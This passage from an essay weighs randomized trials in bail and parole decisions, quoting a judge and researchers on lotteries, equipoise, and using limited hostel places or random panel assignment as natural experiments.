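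Others object that a lottery withholds a benefit whose value is already clear. Ron Rangel, a judge in one of the counties in the bail study, told the San Antonio Report that "we don't necessarily need a Harvard study" to know that jail harms nonviolent offenders. In the same article, Jim Greiner, one of the researchers, said the researchers weren't sure yet. He said bail might deter misconduct, or the harm of jail might turn out to be small. Christopher Griffin, who directs empirical research at the University of Arizona's law school, told Law360 that a randomized trial is "the best we've got" for finding out which reforms work.

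Supporters can add that detaining people on untested predictions is itself an experiment, done without their consent and without any record of the results. This is a strong reply to anyone who objects to experiments as such, since ordinary practice imposes a serious harm without checking whether it is justified. It doesn't answer the objection about victims, because a lack of evidence for detention doesn't make release safe. The argument is most convincing when a board doesn't know which choice is better. Medical researchers call this equipoise and generally require it before they assign treatments at random.

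### Using chance that already exists

When places are limited, even people who dislike experiments may accept a lottery. If a supervised hostel has 50 places and 80 suitable candidates, 30 people have to wait whatever the board does. Drawing lots among the 80 creates a fair comparison without releasing more people.

Disagreement between panels also supplies some chance variation if the board assigns cases at random and records who heard each one. Recording panel members' names would take almost no effort, but they were missing from the New York data that Laqueur and Copus used. In England and Wales, Jones said that the makeup of a panel does not affect its decisions. Random assignment would test that claim. If the claim were wrong, the subtraction used for bail judges would show how many of the stricter panels' extra refusals were needless.
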